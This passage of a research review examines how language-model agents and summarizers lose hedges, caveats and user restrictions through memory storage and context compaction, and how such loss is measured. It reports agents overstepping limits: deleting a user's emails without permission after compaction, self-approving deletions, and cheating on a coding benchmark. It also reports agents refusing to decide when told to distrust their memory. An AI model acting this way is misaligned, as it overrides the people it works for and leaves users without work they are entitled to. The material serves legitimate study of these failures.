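### The hedge is still in the embedding

Kwon also checked whether embeddings lose the hedge. The versions with "probably" and "reportedly" had cosine similarities of 0.91 and 0.92 to "Alice's clearance is admin". An equally confident paraphrase scored 0.90, so the similarity score used for search barely reflects the hedge. But a simple classifier using the same embeddings separated hedged from confident claims perfectly, even for names it hadn't seen in training. The embeddings therefore encode the hedge, and Kwon attributes the loss to consolidation, when a model rewrites the remark.

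That conclusion would hold even without the classifier, which Kwon tested on a limited set of wordings, because a search can return the wrong text but, as with negation, can't delete words from it. But when a store holds both a hedged remark and a version without the hedge, as Zep's does, the similarity scores provide little basis for ranking the hedged one higher.

The most promising remedy Kwon tried was telling the extraction model to keep any hedge or attribution in the stored sentence. With hearsay remarks, this cut wrong grants from 45 to 10 percent, and confident statements stayed confident. Labeling a fact stated without a hedge as "unverified" worked less well. With mem0, the agents still wrongly granted 28 to 52 percent of requests, compared with 72 percent without the label. Ordering the agents to distrust the memory stopped the wrong grants, but they then refused to decide even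 when the memory was correct. Letting the agents check the memory against a reliable staff directory also stopped the wrong grants, while still letting them approve legitimate requests.

### An agent that deleted emails without permission

Compaction can remove an instruction from the user. In one case from February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage email, to suggest messages to archive or delete. Yue added "don't action until I tell you to", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. The agent began deleting messages anyway. Yue couldn't stop it by phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

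Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Yue had already tried the agent on a small test inbox. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and Yue said the agent lost the instruction at that point. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes this explanation to Yue.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether compaction could cause such a failure. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails, asked it to suggest deletions, and told it not to act until the user said so. When the session passed 100,000 tokens, the software replaced it with a summary. The researchers ran 20 sessions to this point and continued each one five times, for a total of 100 continuations, with messages such as "Keep going". None of these messages approved a deletion.

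The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 continuations. It did so in 2 of the 25 continuations whose summary kept the restriction (8 percent) and in 28 of the 75 whose summary did not (37 percent). This difference supports Yue's explanation, although the 100 continuations share only 20 summaries and so provide less evidence than 100 separate sessions would.

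Restating the restriction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of cases with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent wrote its own approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and deleted emails in the same step.

### How many restrictions survive compaction

Wang and colleagues then ran a larger test with 15 restrictions, such as never writing the user's phone number in a file, searching the web before answering, and using metric units. They put each restriction in the first user message of 50 long sessions, which covered work with software tools, research, and ordinary chat. A restriction counted as retained if GPT-5.4 judged that a reader could recover it from the summary, even in different words. GPT-5.4's judgments matched a person's on all 50 summaries that both checked.

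On average, the summaries retained 17 percent of the restrictions. The table gives the individual percentages. The "general" prompt is a request for anything that would help continue the task, while the "structured" prompt has a section for the user's constraints and preferences.

| Compaction method | Tools | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
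| LLMLingua-2, which deletes individual words | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 30B, general prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, general prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, general prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, structured prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, general prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, structured prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The 17 percent is a plain average of figures that run from 0 to 98, so it doesn't predict what any particular product will do. Excluding the first two methods, which don't write a summary, raises the average to 23 percent. The chat sessions are also an extreme case. To make each session long enough, the researchers joined about 128 separate conversations on similar topics, which left the restriction hundreds of messages back.

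The researchers also found 126 real restrictions in requests that people had written for software changes. The methods kept these somewhat more often, but none kept more than 28.6 percent. Some restrictions survived only because the agent had repeated them while it worked.

Much of the loss comes from how much the model shortens the text. In the tool sessions, gpt-oss-120b with the general prompt wrote about 670 tokens to summarize a 10,000-token session and about 860 to summarize a 100,000-token one. Each sentence in the longer session was therefore far less likely to appear in the summary. Retention reached about 90 percent in the shorter sessions.

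Retention also depended on where a restriction appeared. With the structured prompt, the same model retained 36 percent of restrictions from the start of a tool session, 57 percent from the middle and 80 percent from the end. Calling a restriction important or repeating it improved retention, but neither made it reliable, and repeating it more than about 30 times brought no further gain.

### Rules about conduct disappear more often than specifications

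*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions in which software had compacted the conversation at least once. A model extracted 269 instructions that were still in force, then checked whether the next summary preserved each one.

| Type of instruction | Missing from the summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work, such as pausing for review between stages | 35.9% |
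| What to leave alone | 36.8% |
| All types | 19% |

The summaries dropped limits on conduct about six times as often as specifications. Overall they kept 81 percent of the instructions, far more than the 17 percent in the other study, partly because specifications were the largest group. But they kept almost two thirds of even the limits on conduct, perhaps because different models wrote the summaries and the instructions didn't all come at the start of a very long session.

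If a summary omits a feature that the agent has already built, the agent can find it again by reading its own files, but those files don't usually record that the user said to leave the login page alone.

Salle and colleagues studied repeated compaction using ProgramBench, a test in which agents rebuild an existing program from scratch. The task has three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. The summarization prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist.

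Some of this rise may come from the mix of models. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. The two GPT models also compacted their sessions several times as often as Claude when the limit was low, so they probably account for most of the late summaries.

The missing rules don't explain why agents cheated in this test, because the cheating began before the first compaction. For the two models with the largest context windows, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacting earlier or later made little difference to task scores. A developer who looked only at those scores couldn't tell that the rules were missing.

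### How a restriction differs from a caveat

A compaction summary that keeps "delete old emails" but drops "don't act until I tell you to" fails in much the same way as a medical summary that keeps a drug's benefit but drops the exception for kidney patients. In both cases, the limit is easy to separate from the instruction or claim it limits, and the text reads well without it.

But a restriction is an order, so it can't be true or false, and the entailment test doesn't apply to it directly. It also governs everything the agent does from then on, while a caveat usually limits one or two claims. Compaction is meant to let an agent continue its work, so a model may reasonably give most of the space to unfinished tasks, whereas the reader of a trial summary wants to know what the trial found.

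Another reason not to apply these percentages to documents is that the summaries in Wang and colleagues' main test were, on average, 182 times shorter than the sessions. At that rate, the 12,000-token insurance policy would shrink to 66 tokens, or about two sentences, which is less than most people want from a policy summary.

### Storing restrictions separately

To prevent this loss, Wang and colleagues keep restrictions in a list separate from the summary. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and looks for instructions that would still apply if the user changed the subject. It adds each new one to the list, and the software attaches the whole list to the summary after every compaction. Because no model summarizes the list, further compactions can't remove or weaken the instructions on it.

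The list contained 95.1 percent of the restrictions in research sessions, 93.7 percent in tool sessions and 90.3 percent in chat. The researchers also tested whether a model would follow the restrictions by offering it two responses, one of which broke a restriction. The model chose the permitted response about 54 percent of the time with the summary alone, close to the 50 percent expected by chance, and 93 to 96 percent of the time with the list attached. Reading all the user messages in a session took 13 seconds at most.

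Telling the summarizing model to preserve every restriction helped much less. In chat sessions, the instruction raised retention from 1.3 to 24.8 percent for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3 to 37.6 percent for Qwen3.

The main test of the list used 15 invented restrictions, each in a single clear sentence, and real users are often vaguer. The procedure Wang and colleagues describe adds restrictions but never removes them, so "don't act until I tell you to" would have stayed on the list after Yue approved the deletions, and the agent would have had to work out that it no longer applied.

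### Would a separate list work for caveats?

None of these studies tried the method on documents, but it should keep later summaries from losing caveats if software copies the caveats from the original and attaches them to each summary. Finding the caveats would be harder, because they can be anywhere in a document and may not look like caveats. Wang and colleagues' extractor only had to read what the user wrote, which in the research sessions was a single message. When Wake and colleagues had a model pick out the medical sentences in video transcripts, it found only 23 percent of them.

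The list would also have to record which claim each caveat limits. "Follow-up ended after twelve weeks" would puzzle readers if it appeared at the end of a page of unrelated findings instead of beside the claim about strokes. The list could also become very long if it included every hedge, since at least one sentence in eight contained a hedge in Vincze and colleagues' collections.

Hedges and exceptions are probably better kept in the same sentence as the claim than stored separately. Kwon's agents often acted on an unhedged statement despite its "unverified" label, but they usually didn't act when the statement itself said "probably". For the nelotrine report, the software could save the full sentence, "Nelotrine may lower the risk of stroke in adults over 65 with atrial fibrillation, except in those with severe kidney disease", and require every later summary to use it unchanged. The software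 would then need the list only for caveats stated separately from their claims, such as the twelve-week follow-up.

For most documents, a simpler precaution is to write each new summary from the original. This is too slow and expensive for an agent with 800,000 tokens of history, but not for a 12,000-token policy. A new 300-token summary of the policy would take around five seconds to write and cost about 14 cents at the prices Tirmazi and colleagues used. The model could still omit the exclusion on page 24, but it would have that page in its prompt.

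## Why language models drop qualifiers

Models drop hedges even from single sentences they received in full, so chunking, search errors and repeated summarizing explain only some of the missing qualifiers. Belem and colleagues found the same distortion with randomness turned off, which rules out random variation in a model's output as the reason. Researchers have suggested five causes, and several may operate together. Each should have different effects, so experiments can show which matter most.

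### Shortening

Most sentences still make sense without their qualifiers. "Nelotrine may lower the risk of stroke in adults over 65" makes sense without "may" or the age group, but not without "stroke". If models drop qualifiers to save words, shorter rewrites should overstate their sources more often, and same-length rewrites should rarely do so.

Belem and colleagues found that the more a model shortened a scientific finding, the more likely the new version was to sound more certain. But news versions still raised certainty more often than paraphrases did after the researchers adjusted for length. For several models, 45 to 55 percent of news sentences within one word of the source's length sounded more certain than the source. Matching the lengths seems to have made little difference, since the figure for news sentences of all lengths was 49.6 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 48.6 percent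 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

A model can drop "possibly" and add a word elsewhere, so a text can lose a qualifier without getting shorter. But models also often strengthen a claim by replacing words. Over several rounds of paraphrasing, an X-ray finding that "could represent" pneumonia became one "suggested by" the image, then "evidenced by" it. Claude Haiku and Gemini also strengthened about a fifth of the scientific findings that were already among the most certain, though these had few hedges to cut. Gemini, for example, changed "We show" to "Our analysis proves".

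The clinical results of Du and colleagues also suggest that shortening does not fully explain why models drop qualifiers. Handoff summaries for doctors call for more compression than plain-language versions for patients, yet all three models preserved the original certainty more often in the summaries. Part of that difference may come from the scoring software, which had more trouble with everyday wording.

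Shortening probably matters more for caveats and scope restrictions than for hedges, because cutting a sentence about a twelve-week follow-up can save twenty words, while cutting "may" saves only one. Compaction also lost the most user restrictions when the summaries were a tiny fraction of the original length.

### Imitation of human writing

Models learn to write from human text, and people exaggerate too. Belem and colleagues report that about 30 percent of human-written findings are inflated in the media, citing Brechman and colleagues (2009), Sumner and colleagues (2016), and *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024). If models copy this habit, they should overstate most when they imitate journalism, and their errors should resemble journalists' errors.

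Wührl and colleagues collected about 800 pairs of sentences from medicine, psychology, biology and computer science. Each pair had a finding from a paper and a sentence about it from a news story or a tweet. People with a degree in or near the relevant field rated the certainty of each sentence on a four-point scale, identified any causal claim, and judged which sentence in the pair was more general. They also compared how sensational the sentences were.

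| Change from the paper | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| More certain | 33.0% | 32.9% |
| More general | 42.5% | 67.4% |
| Less general | 28.5% | 16.5% |
| Stronger causal claim | 14.2% | 12.4% |
| Clearly more sensational | 39.6% | 50.6% |

In one pair, the paper reported that fathers' conversations about weight were linked to dieting and unhealthy weight control in adolescents. The news version said that parents who talk to their kids about weight could cause eating disorders. It widened the claim from fathers to parents and turned a correlation into a cause, but "could" made it sound less certain than the paper.

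Certainty changed in 60 percent of all pairs and rose in 33 percent, so it must have fallen in about 27 percent. A model that copied these writers would weaken claims almost as often as it strengthened them. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B came close to this balance with scientific findings, but the other three models in Belem and colleagues' main test clearly strengthened more findings than they weakened.

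The 60 percent figure is probably too high, because raters often disagreed about certainty (kappa 0.20), so some of the apparent changes must be noise. Belem and colleagues' model judge detected changes in only 23.9 percent of news sentences from the same source collection. The two samples only partly overlap, but the gap is large enough that human and model error rates can be compared only when both were measured with the same method.

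Wührl and colleagues also ran trained classifiers on about 107,000 more pairs. The classifiers rated most tweets as more certain than the papers, with a smaller effect in news, whereas human raters found that news and tweets raised certainty equally often. The human ratings are the safer evidence, since the certainty classifier scored only 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The best evidence that models imitate human writers is that they change certainty more often in some types of writing than in others. All five models changed the certainty of more findings when writing news copy than when paraphrasing, and some adopted the stock phrases of science journalism. Radiologists have firm conventions for expressing doubt, and models changed X-ray sentences less often. But they still strengthened many hedged ones, which imitating radiologists wouldn't explain. Du and colleagues suggest that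 models may have learned from simplified texts whose writers had removed hedges to make the texts easier to read.

Models also learn from research papers and abstracts, many of which contain spin. Expert summaries may be better examples, since Peters and Chin-Yee found that those in *NEJM Journal Watch* were not significantly broader than the articles they summarized. A model's summary could therefore be better or worse depending on which kind of writing the prompt leads it to imitate.

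### Training on human preferences

A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which usually includes training on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a reward model to predict which answer people would choose. They then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer answers without hedges, the assistant may learn to leave hedges out, even when the source contains them.

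In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used an open reward model to score answers to questions about capital cities, with and without openings such as "I think it's". Plain statements received the highest average score, 4.03, compared with 0.82 for answers with openings that expressed certainty and −1.86 for those with openings that expressed doubt. A summary that drops "may" leaves plain wording, which still sounds confident. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues found that people relied on plain answers about 90 percent of the time, as often as on emphatic ones.

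The researchers also compared how models from different stages of training answered exam questions. The base and supervised versions of GPT-3 expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the version trained on human preferences expressed certainty more often. The base and chat versions of Llama 2 differed in a similar way.

The human ratings used to train the reward model showed a much smaller bias against expressions of doubt, which appeared in 5.02 percent of the answers that people rejected and 4.47 percent of those they chose. The difference may reflect errors in the answers rather than a dislike of hedging, because a writer who is unsure is also more likely to be wrong. Zhou and colleagues pooled four collections of ratings, only one of which concerned summaries, so the result doesn't show how people rate hedges in summaries.

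Newer reward models have the same bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. A good reward model should rank the four possible answers in this order:

correct and direct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong and direct

The five reward models often score a direct wrong answer higher than a hedged correct one. Adding the hedge to the correct answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The model that Zhou and colleagues had tested had the smallest drop, at 9.4 points, while the four newer ones dropped by between 22.6 and 30.6 points. The models also usually scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a major ranking of reward models, scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher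 on only 0.7 percent of mathematics questions and 2.4 percent of general knowledge questions.

Fein and colleagues removed almost all of this penalty by subtracting a single pattern from the reward models' internal activity, with little effect on the models' overall accuracy. The penalty therefore seems to be a response to an answer's wording, largely separate from how the models score its correctness.

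Some developers penalize hedges on purpose. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training image-captioning models that allows each caption a number of hedges based on its length. Each additional "possibly" or "might be" cuts the reward by about 10 percent, and five extra ones cut it by 39 percent. The penalty stops a model from hedging everything to avoid being marked wrong, but a similar rule would harm a summarizer, which should keep as many hedges as the source requires.

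None of these experiments measured how summaries treat a source's hedges. A reward model might penalize "I'm not entirely sure", which expresses the answering model's own doubt, but accept "the trial suggests", which reports someone else's.

Im and Färber (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, had GPT-4o mini simplify expert summaries of computer science papers. Readers from other scientific and technical fields preferred the simplified version to the original for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments and for simplicity in 70. Im and Färber didn't ask them which version was more faithful to the paper, and they didn't count hedges. The result shows only that people can have good reasons to prefer a simplified text without checking what it lost. If developers trained a model on such choices, they could accidentally reward it for dropping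 qualifiers.

Peters and Chin-Yee also reason that a model still in development should overgeneralize less than a finished one, and they found that ChatGPT-4.5, then a research preview, did overgeneralize less than ChatGPT-4o. This is weak support, because we can't tell from the label "preview" how much preference training a model has had, and the two models differ in many other ways.

### The model's own belief in the claim

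A model may state a finding more firmly than the source does because its training data supports the finding. If so, it would likely strengthen claims that fit its training data and weaken those that don't. The effect would likely be smaller in summaries of radiology reports, because the model has no information about the patient beyond the report.

The lower distortion rates for X-ray sentences fit this last prediction. But Belem and colleagues tested belief more directly and found little evidence that it drove the changes. They asked models whether they supported or opposed each scientific claim and how certain they were, then combined the answers into one score. If belief drove the changes, models would have strengthened the claims they supported most. The correlation (Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1) was about −0.1, close to zero and opposite to the predicted direction.

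The test is limited because a model's stated opinion may not capture everything that influences its writing. A model that has often encountered "statins reduce heart attacks" might reproduce that familiar wording when it summarizes a cautious paper about statins, whatever it answers when asked if the claim is true. Belem and colleagues suggest a similar reason why scientific findings change more than X-ray sentences. Invented findings, such as those about nelotrine, would help test this because no model could have seen them before.

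### Failure to recognize qualifiers

A model can't deliberately preserve a hedge that it misunderstands. If misunderstanding is the main reason models drop hedges, they should also fail when someone asks them directly what a hedge means, and they should drop the hardest hedges most often.

Du and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 short extracts from clinical records, 100 for each of their five levels of certainty. The prompt named a condition, defined the levels, and asked the model to quote the words indicating the condition's certainty and choose a level. It chose correctly in 78.4 percent of cases. When the same model rewrote whole documents, it preserved the level for only 39 percent of the diagnoses it kept in versions for patients and 46 percent of those it kept in handoff summaries.

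The model still classified 81.6 percent of extracts correctly when a prompt contained five of them. Comparing extracts seemed to help it tell "probable" from "possible", the hardest distinction for it. It was worse at ranking, and put all five in the right order only 48 percent of the time.

The gap between 78 percent and 39 to 46 percent suggests that recognition isn't the main problem, but the gap's true size is uncertain. The scoring software may have missed some faithful rewrites, making the model's rewriting seem worse than it was. Classification was also the easier task, because the prompt supplied a short extract and pointed to the condition.

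When Du and colleagues told Gemini to keep uncertain statements uncertain, the share of diagnoses that kept their level of certainty in handoff summaries rose from 46 to 63 percent. The instruction didn't explain what any hedge meant, so the model must already have been able to recognize many of the hedges it had been dropping. Du and colleagues conclude that the difficulty may lie in how much priority a model gives to preserving uncertainty relative to brevity and fluency.

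This result fits well with the first three causes, because a tight word limit, habits learned from human writing and rewards for plain answers could each give hedges a low priority. It doesn't show which of them do, and it doesn't rule out that models fail to recognize other qualifiers. In Kwon's memory tests, two models treated "reportedly" as if it weren't there. A caveat that never names the claim it limits is harder to recognize than "possible" beside a diagnosis.

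### An experiment to separate the causes

The most useful experiment would give the same rewriting task to versions of one model from before and after post-training. Ordinary pairs of base and assistant models aren't enough. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) points out that such pairs differ in instruction training, safety filtering and formatting as well as preference training, and that Meta doesn't release the versions in between.

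Some developers release versions of a model from several stages of training, and comparing them can show when a habit appears. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) used OLMo 3.1 32B, OLMo 3 7B and Tulu 3 8B, which are available as base models and after supervised training on example answers, preference training and reinforcement learning. The study measured how much a user's stated opinion increased a model's agreement with it. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the largest change came with preference training, and the effect grew from 19 to 42 points.

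*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) made a similar comparison for confident errors and found 63 in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 621 after later stages of Tulu 3 training. The study didn't use a rewriting task, and it measured confidence from the probabilities a model gave its words, which may differ from how certain the text sounds.

For qualifiers, each version would rewrite the same hedged findings, some real and some invented, as paraphrases and as news, both at full length and at half length. It would then classify the hedge in each source sentence. The causes predict different results:

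| Cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Shortening | Every version loses more hedges at half length and few at full length |
| Imitation | The base model already overstates findings, especially in news |
| Human preferences | Overstatement rises sharply after preference training |
| Belief | Models strengthen findings they accept more often than invented ones |
| Recognition | The lost hedges are mostly those the same version misclassifies |

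Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so every version of the model being tested would need the same worked examples in its prompt. Those examples could themselves teach the model to keep or drop hedges, so researchers would have to repeat the test with several sets. A rise in dropped hedges after supervised training would also be hard to interpret, because the answers used for that training may come from assistants that had already had preference training.

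Researchers could avoid that problem by training two copies of the supervised version on the same pairs of summaries. The summaries in each pair would differ only in whether they keep the source's hedges. The first copy would be trained to prefer the hedged summary, and the second the unhedged one. If the second copy then dropped more hedges from new documents, the preferences must have caused the difference. To find out whether ordinary preference training has the same effect, researchers would also need to know how often real raters choose the unhedged summary.

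## How to measure the loss and find where it occurs

An experiment like that needs a count of lost qualifiers, and the usual scores for summaries don't provide one.

### Word overlap and similarity

ROUGE, one of the oldest scores, counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, usually written by a person. In its simplest form, it is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. Suppose the reference is "Nelotrine may lower the risk of stroke in adults over 65". A summary that changes "may" to "will" shares 10 of its 11 words and scores 20/22, or 0.91. The faithful paraphrase "For people past 65, nelotrine possibly cuts stroke risk" shares only four words and scores 8/20, or 0.40.

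BERTScore compares the embeddings of words, so a synonym can count as a match. Du and colleagues got BERTScores between 82.0 and 86.5 percent for their rewritten clinical records, although under the basic prompts the models had kept the original certainty of fewer than half the diagnoses. Telling the models to keep uncertain statements uncertain raised BERTScore by about 2 points and the share of diagnoses that kept their original certainty by 7 to 19 points. However, a single BERTScore is almost useless for judging hedges, because two sets of handoff summaries both scored about 84.6 even though one kept the original certainty of 56 percent of diagnoses and the other 46 percent.

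Comparing a single embedding of the source with a single embedding of the summary works no better. *Focus On Facts* (2026) tested this on 1,600 news summaries that experts had rated for consistency with the source. Similarity had a correlation of only 0.21 with the ratings. The correlation fell to 0.02 with an embedding model trained to respond more strongly to factual differences, perhaps because leaving facts out lowered the scores of faithful summaries. A useful score has to distinguish omissions that are harmless from those that drop an exception.

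### Entailment checkers

An entailment checker tests whether the source supports the summary's claims. *PrefixNLI* (2025) uses one called MiniCheck, which compares each sentence of a summary with the whole source. The summary's score is the proportion of sentences that pass. A good checker should reject "Nelotrine lowers the risk of stroke" if the source has "may lower". But omitting a caveat doesn't lower the score. In the invented trial where nelotrine reduced strokes and doubled serious bleeding, a summary that reported only the reduction in strokes would score 100 percent.

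Checkers' scores can also change when the wording of a summary changes but its accuracy doesn't. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested six checkers on summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. GPT-4o altered each summary in seven ways meant to preserve its accuracy, such as paraphrasing it, shortening it or adding logically equivalent negations. In one example, "a computationally expensive process" became "not a computationally inexpensive process". A reliable checker would give both versions the same score.

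MiniCheck's scores changed little under most of the rewrites, but it handled negations poorly, especially in the legal summaries. UniEval, another checker, failed on negated versions in all three collections. AlignScore's scores dropped sharply when GPT-4o paraphrased, negated or shortened the legal summaries.

Some of the lower scores for negated summaries may be correct, because GPT-4o didn't always preserve the meaning. One original says that certain programs learn from observations, usually from large datasets, but the "equivalent" version says that they do not learn from observations, usually from small datasets. An automatic check found more contradictions in the negated summaries than in the other rewrites. Mujahid and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4o had added negations as instructed, but nobody checked the rewrites by hand. The test therefore shows that the checkers are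 unstable, but not how often they were wrong about negation.

The way such checkers handle long documents is a bigger problem for caveats. In this study, software found the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence, scored the summary sentence against each of them, and kept the highest score. Including two neighbouring sentences on each side raised AlignScore's average on the original legal summaries from 0.36 to 0.64. But because only the highest score is kept, one supporting passage is enough. A summary sentence repeating the promise on page 6 of the travel insurance policy would count as fully supported, regardless of the exclusions for earlier illness on page 24.

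### Human ratings of whole summaries

Developers often choose a checker because it agrees with human ratings, but those ratings can fail to reflect a single unfaithful sentence. Researchers usually define a summary as faithful only if every sentence is. Under this strict definition, a summary with two faithful sentences out of three scores 0, while averaging the sentence scores gives 0.67. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examines whether human ratings are closer to the strict score or the average.

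Five language models judged each sentence in four collections of summaries, where people had rated each summary as a whole. In two collections, the human ratings correlated better with the average score than with the strict score for all five models. In the other two, this was true for three of the five. The differences in correlation were modest, at most 0.14, and they depend on the models' judgments being reasonably accurate.

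In 2 to 40 percent of the summaries that people had rated faithful, depending on the collection, all five models flagged at least one sentence. A reviewer examined up to 25 of these summaries per collection and confirmed between 50 and 89 percent of the flagged sentences as errors, including overstatements and wrong attributions. A checker tuned to match people's faithfulness ratings could therefore learn to accept a summary in which one sentence has lost its exception. People who rate summaries for this purpose should judge each claim separately.

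### Why model judges miss omissions

Asking a language model whether anything is missing is an unreliable way to find omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built about 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with one accurate note and one containing a single planted error. Eight versions of a model judge scored the flawed note lower in 79 to 94 percent of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50 to 63 percent when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50 percent. This is probably because an omission leaves no text for the judge to examine.

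In practice, a judge must assess a note without an accurate version to compare it with. One of the eight judges flagged 42 percent of the notes with omissions but also 32 percent of the accurate notes, so its flags were weak evidence of an omission.

Detection improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript of the consultation, without seeing the note, and then checked the note for each fact. This method flagged 24.6 percent of notes with omissions and 2.7 percent of accurate notes. A single prompt that included both steps flagged 36.9 percent and 6.2 percent. Both missed most omissions, especially when another mention of the fact remained in the note. The researchers built the test from lists of facts, which may favour methods that use such lists. However, a separately written method that also listed facts and checked for them did about as well at telling the paired notes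 apart, so that advantage probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

Another method edits the source instead of searching the summary. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, change one fact in the source and measure how much less probable a language model then finds the same summary:

dependence = (average log-probability of the summary's words given the original source) − (the same average given the edited source)

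Karkehabadi and colleagues test a summary by changing a detail in the source and measuring how much the summary's probability falls. If "severe kidney disease" in the source becomes "severe liver disease", a summary that mentions the kidney exception should become much less probable, while one that omits it should change little. On 80 pairs of summaries, 24 of them about qualifications, this method scored 0.76 to 0.83 at telling complete summaries from incomplete ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method that compared only texts scored 0.64. But when the researchers corrected for the effect of harmless rewording in the source, their method's score fell to between 0.59 and 0.62, which means that much of what it detects is wording.

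### Scoring each qualifier

The results of Fox and colleagues suggest a procedure that also works for qualifiers:

1. List the source's claims, each with its qualifiers, before reading the summary. Put a separate caveat beside the claim it limits.
2. Find each claim in the summary, even if the wording differs.
3. Score each qualifier as kept, weakened, removed or reversed, and record any that the summary added.

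Suppose a model summarizes the original nelotrine passage like this:

> Nelotrine probably lowers the risk of stroke in adults with atrial fibrillation. Patients may tolerate the tablets well. Nelotrine also prevents heart attacks.

| Claim | Qualifier in the source | In the summary | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers stroke risk | "may" | "probably" | Weakened |
| Lowers stroke risk | "over 65" | Missing | Removed |
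| Lowers stroke risk | "with atrial fibrillation" | Same words | Kept |
| Lowers stroke risk | "except in those with severe kidney disease" | Missing | Removed |
| Tablets tolerated well | "according to the manufacturer" | Missing | Removed |
| Tablets tolerated well | None | "may" | Added |
| Prevents heart attacks | "no evidence that" | Missing | Reversed |

The summary keeps one of the source's six qualifiers, or 17 percent. A "weakened" qualifier limits the claim less than it did in the source, which makes the claim stronger.

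If a summary omits a claim entirely, that claim's qualifiers should be left out of the count. Otherwise, omitting a manufacturer's opinion would count as the same error as presenting it as fact. A caveat stated separately stays in the count as long as the summary includes the claim it limits. Omitted claims need their own list, because one of them may be about a serious harm.

The results should list each category separately. In a single net figure, an added hedge would cancel a lost one, as happened in the overall counts of overgeneralization. Reporting negations separately from hedges also avoids the confusion in the clinical study, where either could lose its cue but only the loss of a negation reversed the finding.

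The answer key should come from the source rather than from expert-written summaries, which also contain errors. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In one, a doctor's "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis.

Some lost qualifiers matter much more than others, so graders need to rate the importance of each one, using a written rubric. When two models graded the importance of clinical details without a rubric, their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.18). With a rubric, two other models reached 0.66 on a different set of details. The change of models and details may explain part of the improvement.

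### Comparing the tools

Four kinds of tool can do part of the scoring automatically.

| Tool | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cue list | Finding common hedges and negations in many documents | Misses unlisted wording and can link a cue to the wrong claim |
| Trained classifier | Rating the certainty of single sentences | Often can't tell fairly certain from very certain text |
| Pairwise model judge | Comparing the certainty of two versions of a claim | Doesn't detect missing claims or lost scope restrictions |
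| Question checklist | Checking several kinds of qualifier | One lost exception can disappear in an average |

A cue list takes little compute, and its decisions are easy to inspect. Shao and Sourati compared a list of 540 hedges with other methods on 949 sentences they had labelled by hand. Two trained classifiers matched the labels much more closely than the list did. They also beat the 2023 version of GPT-4, but that result can't be used to judge current models.

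Only 50 of the 949 sentences had the label "certain", so the classifiers' good result is weak evidence that they can separate firm statements from firmer ones. Belem and colleagues found that older classifiers gave high scores to nearly all the scientific findings they scored, which left little room to register a further increase in certainty.

A pairwise judge avoids this by comparing the two versions directly. However, it compares only how confident they sound, so it may rate "lowers the risk of stroke in adults" and "lowers the risk of stroke in adults over 65" as equal. Belem and colleagues validated their judge only for texts that make the same claim, so users need to match the claims first.

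A checklist can cover more kinds of qualifier. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 30 questions for judging summaries, in five groups of six. A model answers each question with a score from 1 to 10, and software averages the scores within each group. A small neural network trained on human ratings of English examples then turns the five averages into a verdict.

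One group is about certainty. Its six questions ask whether the summary:

- presents an uncertain claim as definite
- adds confidence or precision, with words such as "proves" or "exactly"
- matches the source's wording for probabilities
- omits hedges such as "may"
- attributes claims to the same people, studies or evidence
- turns a hypothesis into an established fact

A question in another group asks about omitted conditions, limitations and exceptions.

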